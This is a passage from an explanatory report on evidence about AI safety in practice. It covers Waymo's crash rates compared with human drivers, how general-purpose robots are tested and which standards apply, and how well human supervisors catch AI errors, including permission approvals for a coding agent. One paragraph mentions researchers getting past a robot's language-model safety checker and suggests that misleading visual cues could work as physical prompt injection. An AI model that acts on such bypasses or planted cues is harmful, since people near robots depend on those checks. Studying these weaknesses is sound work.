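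Austin's result is almost meaningless because one fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate there 48 per cent below the human rate instead of 3 per cent above it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had.

The IIHS study found a small reduction in crashes in San Francisco, but Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there. Part of the reason is that IIHS included crashes without injuries. When only injury crashes are counted, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer than human drivers in the IIHS data. The human benchmarks also differ, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's figures and 1.27 in IIHS's. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of streets, because IIHS included Oakland and surrounding areas, while Waymo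 gave more weight to the dense parts of the city where its taxis work. Waymo's approach is reasonable, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on how well it matched the streets.

The mix of cities made almost no difference to the overall result, although San Francisco accounted for about a third of Waymo's miles and only an eighth of the human miles. If human drivers had driven Waymo's miles in each city and crashed at the usual human rate there, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is still 67 per cent fewer.

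Teoh told Claims Journal (2026) that it was fair to say the cars had "lower crash rates than humans in the areas they operate", and the evidence supports little beyond that.

### Deaths

Waymo has now driven almost as far as RAND's 275 million miles, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. The L.A. Times describes three, none of which appears to have been Waymo's fault. In San Francisco, an empty Waymo was one of at least five vehicles in a collision that killed a person and an animal. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. The third crash killed a pedestrian in Dallas in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover.

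A fair comparison has to include crashes that were not Waymo's fault, because the human figures include blameless drivers too. At the rate IIHS found for human drivers, cars driven 271.3 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars were involved in only the two fatal crashes in San Francisco and Arizona, their true average over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2. The record somewhat favours Waymo, but because that range includes six, it does not show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

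Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths. It points instead to a simulation of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This result is encouraging, but the simulation covers only crashes that human drivers caused or failed to avoid. Driverless cars might cause kinds of fatal crashes that people rarely cause.

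### Is the average driver a fair opponent?

The average human crash rate includes crashes by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average does not make a car safe, and that comparing the car with a careful driver would be equally legitimate. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It also points out that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers in the same way, because the number of miles they drive is unknown. The average is a sensible benchmark for a city that expects the taxis to replace ordinary driving. For a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi with a sober driver, the safety gain may be smaller than the headline figures.

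Waymo's cars are also newer than most cars on the road. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo allowed for this by including a separate comparison with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92 per cent fewer than human drivers overall, so the age of the cars explains very little of the gap.

Good weather may partly explain Waymo's crash record. Waymo says its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its figures nor the human ones include driving in snow. The comparison is therefore fair for those cities, but not for places with snowy winters, such as Minneapolis. In the IIHS study, only 2 of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads. About 41 per cent happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of the human crashes. These figures can't be used to judge whether Waymo handles rain or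 darkness better than people do, because the mileage data do not include the weather or the time of day.

A driverless car may also have nobody inside to injure, as in 31 of the 64 crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared moderately severe crashes of driverless vehicles from several companies with crashes of human-driven vehicles. Somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes, 44 per cent of the driverless crashes with a passenger on board, and 66 per cent of the human-driven crashes. Empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human-driven crashes. They cannot explain Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in airbag deployments, because its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

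### Missing miles

Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other companies' driverless cars are. IIHS counted 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise did not publish enough mileage data for outsiders to tell whether 41 crashes is high for the distance its cars drove. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*.

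Jang compared types of crash, which does not require mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In rear-end crashes, the driverless car was usually the one in front. This comparison does not measure how often driverless cars crash, because a company whose cars crashed ten times as often as human drivers could have the same mix of crash types. Waymo accounted for 79 per cent of the driverless incidents in the data, so the pattern may not hold for smaller companies.

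IIHS says the federal data cannot support continuous monitoring of a much larger fleet. Companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive, several records may describe one crash, and some written accounts are blacked out entirely. The data also do not distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only gives guidance. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and place, and they warn that reading every account by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. The 2025 change to the reporting rules should help a little because it brought the damage threshold for reporting a crash closer to the one for human drivers.

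The written accounts also come from the companies. Jang used a language model to read them and decide which vehicle had hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of these from the accounts. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but IIHS relied on similar accounts to judge which vehicle hit the other. IIHS's overall crash rate is less affected by this problem because it includes crashes regardless of fault.

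### Faults that an average hides

Driverless cars can have a low crash rate and still have a serious fault in a particular situation. By November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo issued a recall and updated the software late that year, but the cars kept passing stopped buses. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had failed. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

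Passing a stopped school bus counts as a crash only if the car hits something, so these violations barely affect the crash rate. Human drivers also pass stopped buses. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a bus in Austin that six vehicles passed on 12 January 2026, including a Waymo whose remote assistant had given it a wrong answer. We can't tell whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are more likely to pass a stopped bus without knowing how many each group encounters. But children getting off a bus depend on every driver stopping, and a good record at junctions does not reduce that risk.

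Waymo's cars showed a similar weakness with closed freeway lanes. Waymo paused freeway service in May 2026, and in June it recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars had driven into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). It resumed freeway service in the summer. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after three of them entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States and issued another recall, but it was still working on a fix on 20 November.

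Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and no car had crashed in the closed lanes. A crash there would not have affected the 82 per cent figure, because Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. The pause shows how restricting the operating domain can contain a problem, since Waymo could withdraw the whole fleet from freeways while it looked for a fix. It also shows that Waymo had expanded the domain before its cars could reliably handle everything in it.

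Other recalls followed a car that drove into a flooded road in San Antonio and a collision that involved an officer directing traffic. A single car rarely encounters floods, roadworks or hand signals, but a large fleet encounters them routinely. If one car misreads a closed lane, others running the same software are likely to do the same, whereas human drivers may not all make the same mistake. However, one successful software update can correct the whole fleet.

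### Another Level 4 system

Autoware is a free, open-source driving system that many researchers use. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track for automated vehicles. The first test covered 14 basic skills, such as following another car and turning left across traffic. The researchers ran each situation three times, and a single collision meant Autoware failed that skill.

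Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests, and its collision rate varied widely among those it failed. It stopped for pedestrians at marked crossings, but collided in 79 per cent of the cases in which a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. It also failed the left-turn test, although it collided in fewer than 3 per cent of cases.

The second test estimated a crash rate over whole trips. The researchers built simulated traffic from records of real driving and checked that the simulated human drivers crashed about as often as drivers in Michigan, roughly 3 times per million miles. They made other vehicles manoeuvre dangerously more often, so that crashes would happen sooner, and corrected for this when calculating the rate. Autoware crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, or about 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

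Autoware's crash rate in simulation does not translate directly into a rate on real streets. The simulation may exaggerate some of Autoware's weaknesses, and its definition of a crash differs from IIHS's. But the conditions were easy, with daylight, no rain and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. Differences in method are unlikely to explain most of the gap between 3,000 crashes per million miles and Waymo's 1.28.

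The researchers also ran short tests on the real track, where they tested only two skills, and a Tesla with driver-assistance software passed both. As well as providing crash counts, the simulation showed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem. Autoware and Waymo's software are both Level 4 systems because the level depends on who is meant to do the driving and in what conditions, not on how well the car drives.

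## How far has the testing of general-purpose robots come?

Waymo's cars all do the same job, so researchers can compare them by crashes per mile. A general-purpose robot is supposed to do many jobs, from folding laundry to loading a machine, and nobody has a common unit like the mile for comparing robots across those jobs.

A fixed industrial arm is much easier to assess than a general-purpose robot. It repeats movements an engineer has programmed, on parts that always arrive in the same place, and usually works behind a fence. The newer robots run on learned models, follow spoken or written instructions, and are meant to work near people and handle objects that could be anywhere. The clinic might, for example, try one that puts boxes of gloves away in a cupboard.

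### From a picture to a movement

Many of these robots run on a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). Developers take a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it on recordings of robots at work until it can produce movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, describe the usual steps. The model receives the latest camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. From these it predicts a *chunk* of H future actions:

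A = (a₁, a₂, …, a_H)

Each action is a short list of numbers, such as how far to move the hand and whether to close the gripper. Some models choose each number from a fixed set of values, much as a chatbot chooses its next word. Many newer models start from random numbers and refine them over several rounds into a smooth movement. The robot carries out part of the chunk of actions, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

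The web has plenty of pictures of gloves but no data on how a robot's joints should move to pick them up. Most of this movement data comes from people steering robots through tasks by remote control. One well-known model, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of it.

The clinic's robot may therefore recognise a box of gloves but fail to pick it up if it is half empty or at an odd angle. Contact is a particular problem. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a review of 113 papers on robot hands, explains that a finger can push but not pull, so the equations of motion change each time it touches or releases something. The hand also hides the object from the camera. Simulators only approximate contact, and a simulated finger may sink slightly into the object it holds, so a grip that works in simulation may slip in reality.

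Errors accumulate over a robot's long jobs, as they do over an AI agent's long tasks. Most VLAs also use only what the robot senses at that moment, so once the cupboard door is shut, the robot may have no record of whether the gloves are inside. A few newer designs store selected pictures, which gives them several minutes of memory.

### Eighteen successes in 20 attempts

Testing a real robot is slow because somebody has to put everything back after each attempt, so researchers often judge a robot on a few dozen attempts. Only 70 of the 113 papers Abuelsamen examined give the number of attempts behind a reported success rate.

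Suppose the clinic's robot succeeds 18 times out of 20. The usual quick formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval gives 77 to 103 per cent, which is impossible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends better methods for rates near 0 or 100 per cent. One of them finds the lower limit by asking what success rate p would give the robot only a 2.5 per cent chance of doing this well or better:

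190p^18(1 − p)^2 + 20p^19(1 − p) + p^20 = 0.025

The three terms are the chances of exactly 18, 19 and 20 successes. Solving for p gives a lower limit of about 0.68, and a similar calculation using the chance of 18 or fewer successes gives an upper limit of 0.99. Another recommended method, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 0.70 to 0.97, so the robot might fail anywhere from about once in 30 attempts to nearly once in three.

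More attempts narrow the range slowly. These are Wilson intervals for a robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time in the test:

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83–94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88–92% |

Comparing two robots takes even more work. According to *Physical AI*, testers need about 356 attempts with each robot to reliably tell a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a way to cut the number of attempts by up to 70 per cent. Testers check the results as they come in, stop once the evidence is strong enough, and score how far the robot got through the task instead of only whether it finished.

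Extra attempts do not help if laboratories define success differently. Abuelsamen found that 98 of the 113 papers defined success, each in a different way. One required a robot hand to hold an object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another required only half a second in simulation.

### Toyota's blind trial

Toyota Research Institute ran a much more careful test of what it calls *large behaviour models*, which learn from recordings of many tasks. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, TRI LBM Team (2025) trained such models on about 1,700 hours of recordings, *fine-tuned* them by training them further on one task, and compared them with models that had learned only that task.

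The comparison took 1,800 attempts on real robots, with 50 for each combination of task, model and test condition. The tester did not know which model was controlling the robot, and ran every model, in random order, from the same starting arrangement before moving on to the next arrangement. The tester reset the scene each time by matching the live camera picture to a faint image of the original.

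Human judges were fairly consistent. A separate group rechecked about 27 per cent of nearly 2,700 attempts, including some from earlier rounds, and disagreed about success in 2.3 per cent of them. Disagreement over individual steps was higher, at 6.25 per cent.

The fine-tuned large models did better overall. On five long tasks that were new to them, they had a clearly higher success rate in two and got clearly further in four. The model trained only to set a breakfast table never managed it, and a large model did better with 15 per cent of the recordings for that task. When the testers changed the conditions, success rates fell on most tasks, but the fine-tuned models generally performed better.

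Without fine-tuning, the large models were no better overall than the single-task ones, and worse on some real tasks. A clinic with such a robot might still need to record many demonstrations with its own cupboard. The team also found an error in how it had prepared the training data, which may have especially weakened the large models that were not fine-tuned.

The trial is good evidence about which training method works better, but it doesn't show how reliable the robots would be at work. The team made the tasks hard, aiming for the robots to succeed about half the time. It also tested only one trained copy of each model, so another might have done better or worse.

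### Seven universities, one kind of arm

A single laboratory can test robots in only a few rooms and with only a few objects. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread the testing across seven universities that had the same type of robot arm. Testers chose their own tasks and surroundings. A central server assigned each tester two of seven models without naming them. The tester ran both on the same task and chose the better one.

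The project collected 612 such comparisons. On each task the testers also scored the other five models, and the scores from all 4,284 attempts gave a reference ranking. Rankings from the paired comparisons were closer to this reference than those from a conventional test of 17 tasks and 44 attempts per model, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. But this test favoured RoboArena, because its rankings and the reference came from the same tasks.

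Testers often gave two models the same score for progress but preferred one because it moved more quickly or confidently. These preferences may be useful information, but a robot that moves confidently can still fail at its task. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that letting testers choose their own tasks makes it hard to isolate the effect of one change, such as a different camera angle, and that they tested only one kind of robot.

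### The best results of 2026

The highest scores come from simulation. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, *TurboVLA* (2026) reports 1,952 successes in 2,000 attempts, or 97.6 per cent. Kadam and Parsa list another 2026 model at 98.6 per cent. With 2,000 attempts, chance is no longer the main reason to doubt a score.

The larger problem is that some models seem to have memorised the scenes. Kadam and Parsa cite a test in which two older models that scored above 90 per cent on LIBERO fell to zero when somebody moved the objects slightly. In another, a different camera angle or starting position cut success rates from about 95 per cent to below 30. Newer models may cope better, but a high score on the original scenes can't show that they do.

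Results on real robots are more modest or harder to compare. One 2026 navigation system reached its goal among pedestrians without a collision in 85 per cent of trials. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, reported that its newest model could fold laundry with a type of robot for which the training data included no laundry examples. These are the developers' own results. Even careful papers use small tests. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (October 2026) compares methods on four real tasks with 40 attempts each.

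*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) concludes that general-purpose robots still struggle in ordinary surroundings, and that real-world tests remain the most trusted way to evaluate them. Simulation can make a small number of real trials more informative. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) proposes combining a few real trials with many simulated ones, using the real ones to keep simulator errors from skewing the estimate.

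### Fences, distance and force

A robot putting gloves away could hit and injure a nurse, which is more serious than failing at the task. Traditionally, a fence protects people, and opening its gate stops the robot. Without a fence, engineers mainly rely on keeping distance between the robot and people or limiting the robot's force.

With *speed and separation monitoring*, sensors track people and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. Suppose a nurse walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while its arm moves towards her at 1 metre per second. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, she covers 0.8 metres before the arm stops, and the arm covers about 0.3. The robot must start reacting when she is at least 1.1 metres away, plus a margin for sensor errors.

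With *power and force limiting*, contact is acceptable if it is gentle enough. A 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, set limits for each part of the body, such as 65 newtons for steady pressure on the face and 140 on the hand. Both methods are forms of containment, because they can work whatever movement the learned model produces. But an arm that stays within the force limits can still injure somebody if it is holding a needle.

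The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, absorbed that specification in its 2025 revision, according to Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*. The revision also replaced the term "cobot" (collaborative robot) with "collaborative applications", a better term because the safety of an arm depends on its tool, task and surroundings.

### Why a stop button can cause a fall

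Most industrial arms have brakes that hold them in place when an emergency stop cuts the power. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so cutting the power may make it fall on the person who pressed the button. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.9 metres releases about 600 joules, roughly as much as a 30-kilogram sack dropped from two metres.

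Leaving the power on is also dangerous if the fault is in the software that moves the legs. A safer stop might have the robot crouch or sit down first, but that requires a working balance system. People could also stay out of a falling robot's reach, although this gives up much of the benefit of a robot that works beside them.

Existing standards leave a gap for robots that move around factories. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and that ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, does not apply in factories. ISO, the international standards organisation, is therefore drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. The draft has reached the committee stage. According to Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline (*How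 Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, 2026).

The new standard will cover humanoids only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it leaves out homes and probably the clinic's corridors. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator entirely controls.

### Orders a robot should refuse

Limiting a robot's force would not stop it from obeying an order to mix bleach with ammonia. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, introduced the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether models recognise such dangers. A model reads a description of a situation, sometimes with a picture, and judges whether an instruction is desirable. The researchers compare its answers with people's judgements, both with and without giving the model a written "constitution" such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of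 Robotics. Agreement was highest, at 84.3 per cent, with a constitution that a model had generated. A later version of the benchmark added videos of scenes that turn from safe to dangerous.

A robot may carry out a bad order even if its model recognises that the order is bad. Many VLAs produce only movements, so they can refuse only by staying still. In one of the LIBERO tests that Kadam and Parsa cite, many models largely ignored the instruction, so a robot running one of them cannot be relied on to obey a warning either. Refusal may therefore depend on a separate language model that checks each order first, but attackers can get around such models. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did so with a commercial robot dog and two other systems.

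Newer benchmarks test the models that produce the movements. *LIBERO-VIFO* (2026) examines how well and how safely VLAs follow visual cues, and cites two other 2026 VLA safety benchmarks, HazardArena and LIBERO-Safety. Visual cues are worth testing separately because a stranger could place a misleading one where the robot will see it, which would be a physical version of prompt injection.

### Humanoids at work

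The humanoid robots now in factories mostly load, carry and sort. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen robots from the Chinese company Leju at ZhaoFeng, a maker of wheel bearings. Over a year, they ran for about 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98 per cent. These appear to be the companies' own figures. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, and further training data to cope with oil stains and changing light in the factory.

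Each robot worked only about 80 hours in the year. The 1,000 hours must be the total for all the robots, since 60,000 parts at 35 to 40 seconds each take roughly 600 to 700 hours. A skilled worker loads a part in about 15 seconds, and a fixed arm can take as little as 10. At a 98 per cent success rate, somebody would also have to deal with about 1,200 failures in 60,000 parts. The case for the humanoid is that a small factory can move it to another job more easily than a fixed arm.

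The American company Figure made similar claims in November 2025, when it said that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over about 1,250 hours. Larger deployments are still mostly plans. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

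Homes are harder because every kitchen is different and children can't be kept away from the robot. An earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, controlled wheeled robots that cleaned homes not in its training data, but this was a research demonstration by its developer. When the company 1X began taking orders for its NEO household humanoid in October 2025, it said that remote operators could guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before the launch and reported that a person had controlled everything she saw it do in person, though 1X showed her a video of it opening a door by itself.

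Remote control is a reasonable way to collect training data and rescue a stuck robot, though in a home it also lets a stranger see inside. A video of a remotely controlled robot can look exactly like a video of a robot working alone. So before buying a robot for its glove cupboard, the clinic should ask how many hours the robot has worked in similar rooms and how often a person took over.

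## Do human supervisors catch the errors?

Many AI systems have a human supervisor who is supposed to catch their mistakes, such as a radiologist, a clerk or a driver. The supervisor has to notice the mistake, understand it well enough to know what should happen instead, and have the time and means to act. A clerk who spots a wrong refund after the bank has sent it is too late to stop the payment.

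Suppose the clinic's billing agent takes 200 actions a day and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, which makes 10 errors. A clerk who catches 80 per cent of them leaves 2. A clerk who catches 30 per cent leaves 7. In general,

errors that get through = actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

A more accurate agent can therefore lead to more uncaught errors. If the supplier halves the error rate, the agent makes 5 errors a day. But if the clerk comes to trust it and catches 30 per cent of errors instead of 80, then 3.5 get through on an average day instead of 2. The clerk also has less than two and a half minutes to check each action, since there are 200 in an eight-hour day. Researchers measure a catch rate by showing people work that contains known errors and counting how many they correct.

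### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists. Each graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

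| Radiologist's experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect the share of AI errors that the radiologists caught, and even the most experienced missed more than half. The radiologists always saw a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many of these mammograms they would have graded correctly by themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

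A newer study tracked the eyes of readers as they examined mammograms. When the software failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at these cases less closely, so the problem seems to be partly that they never noticed the tumour.

Experience offered more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. Without AI, the inexperienced readers rated scans with no aneurysm as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. When the software wrongly marked something on those scans, that fell to 7 of 30. The very experienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both without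 AI and with the false marks, but the group was so small that this could be due to luck.

Radiologists can do better with AI than without it, despite automation bias. In the MASAI trial, radiologists who used AI found more cancers than those who didn't, with no more false alarms. Even a radiologist who follows most of the software's wrong suggestions can benefit from it if those suggestions are rare enough.

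### Can supervisors lose the skill?

A supervisor also has to keep the ability to do the task without the machine. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues that suggests this ability can fade. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four centres introduced software that points them out. The researchers compared examinations done without the software, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

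All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. Three months is a short time to lose a skill like that, so they may have started to look less carefully. The patients may also explain some of the drop, because the two groups differed in sex and sedation, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded. Zhou points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

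*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before the period with AI and 27.2 per cent after it. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the rise almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination, because the doctors who found more polyps did a larger share of the later examinations.

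The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The software had also not helped those Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it.

### Arrests after a face match

When police search for a suspect with face recognition, the officer is supposed to treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence. At least 16 people are known to have been wrongfully arrested after a match, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, cited in *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, an article on the entertainment news site Attack of the Fanboy. These cases show how the officer's check can fail, but they can't be used to work out what share of wrong matches officers catch,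 because nobody knows how many matches officers checked properly and discarded.

In 2023, facial recognition software at a Reno casino matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that a police officer noticed that the documents contradicted the match but arrested Killinger anyway, because he suspected a conspiracy with somebody at the licensing office. According to the lawsuit, the officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

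Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent almost six months in jail from July 2025, accused of bank thefts in North Dakota. She claims in her lawsuit that she had never been to the state and that a Fargo detective relied on a facial recognition match without checking it against other evidence, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. The court has yet to test these claims, but in March 2026 Fargo's police acknowledged errors in the investigation.

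Written rules did not prevent such arrests. A man arrested for cheque fraud in Florence, Kentucky, in 2024 said in his complaint that police policy there treated matches only as leads. He later showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge let his case against the detective proceed in November 2026 and ruled that an arrest cannot rest on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The threat of personal liability may give officers a stronger reason to check matches than the policy did.

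### Accepting false text

A chatbot's wrong answers are hard to notice because they usually read as smoothly as its right ones. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem that the researchers expected GPT-4 to get wrong. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those who had GPT-4. The consultants were skilled and working in their own field, and many could evidently have found the right answer alone.

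The participants in Bean's medical trial did not know enough to pick out a chatbot's good suggestions. The lawyers who cited cases a chatbot had invented knew how to check them but did not look them up.

The quality of the AI may also affect how carefully people check its work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed CVs with help from AI. Recruiters with the better system read less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. The same problem arose in the clerk example at the start of this section, where a lower error rate came with a lower catch rate.

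### Approving an agent's actions

Until August 2026, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked users for permission by default before it ran commands. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not prove that they were careless, because if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor will approve 99.9 per cent.

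Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, which the system would not actually have run. Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. At the overall rate, a clerk would miss eight or nine of the billing agent's 10 daily errors.

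The testers had none of their own code at risk, and a developer guarding a live database might read the requests more carefully. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated monitor. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same period, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for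 trouble.

This is plausible, but the number of interruptions does not measure how many errors people caught. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). On Anthropic's service for software developers, people were also less involved in the work that is hardest to check. Some human involvement was visible in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones.

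### Drivers and remote assistants

The driver of a Level 2 car, such as a Tesla on Autopilot, has only seconds to notice an error and correct it. The regulator NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes before closing the case in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the car struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash.

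NHTSA faulted the design as well as the drivers, because Autopilot did much of the driving but little to keep drivers' attention on the road. Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, and NHTSA then opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked. The share of Autopilot's errors that drivers catch can't be calculated from crash reports, because they leave out the times a driver took over successfully.

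A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, but it can send a request for help to a remote assistant. Waymo's assistants respond to these requests with information or suggest a path around an obstacle. They do not normally steer the car, whereas remote operators do control the movements of some household humanoids. In February 2026, Waymo said that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

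That ratio works only because the cars rarely request help, and nobody is watching most of them. An assistant cannot correct an error unless the car flags the situation as doubtful. If the software classifies a closed freeway lane as open, nothing triggers a request. The assistant may also be wrong. In the Austin school bus case, the car had stopped and sent a request asking whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with its signals on, and the assistant answered no.

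Requests can also arrive faster than people can answer them. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person first. There were so many requests at once that the answers came late, and cars stood still in the road.

### When two are worse than one

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared the scores with a measure called Hedges' g:

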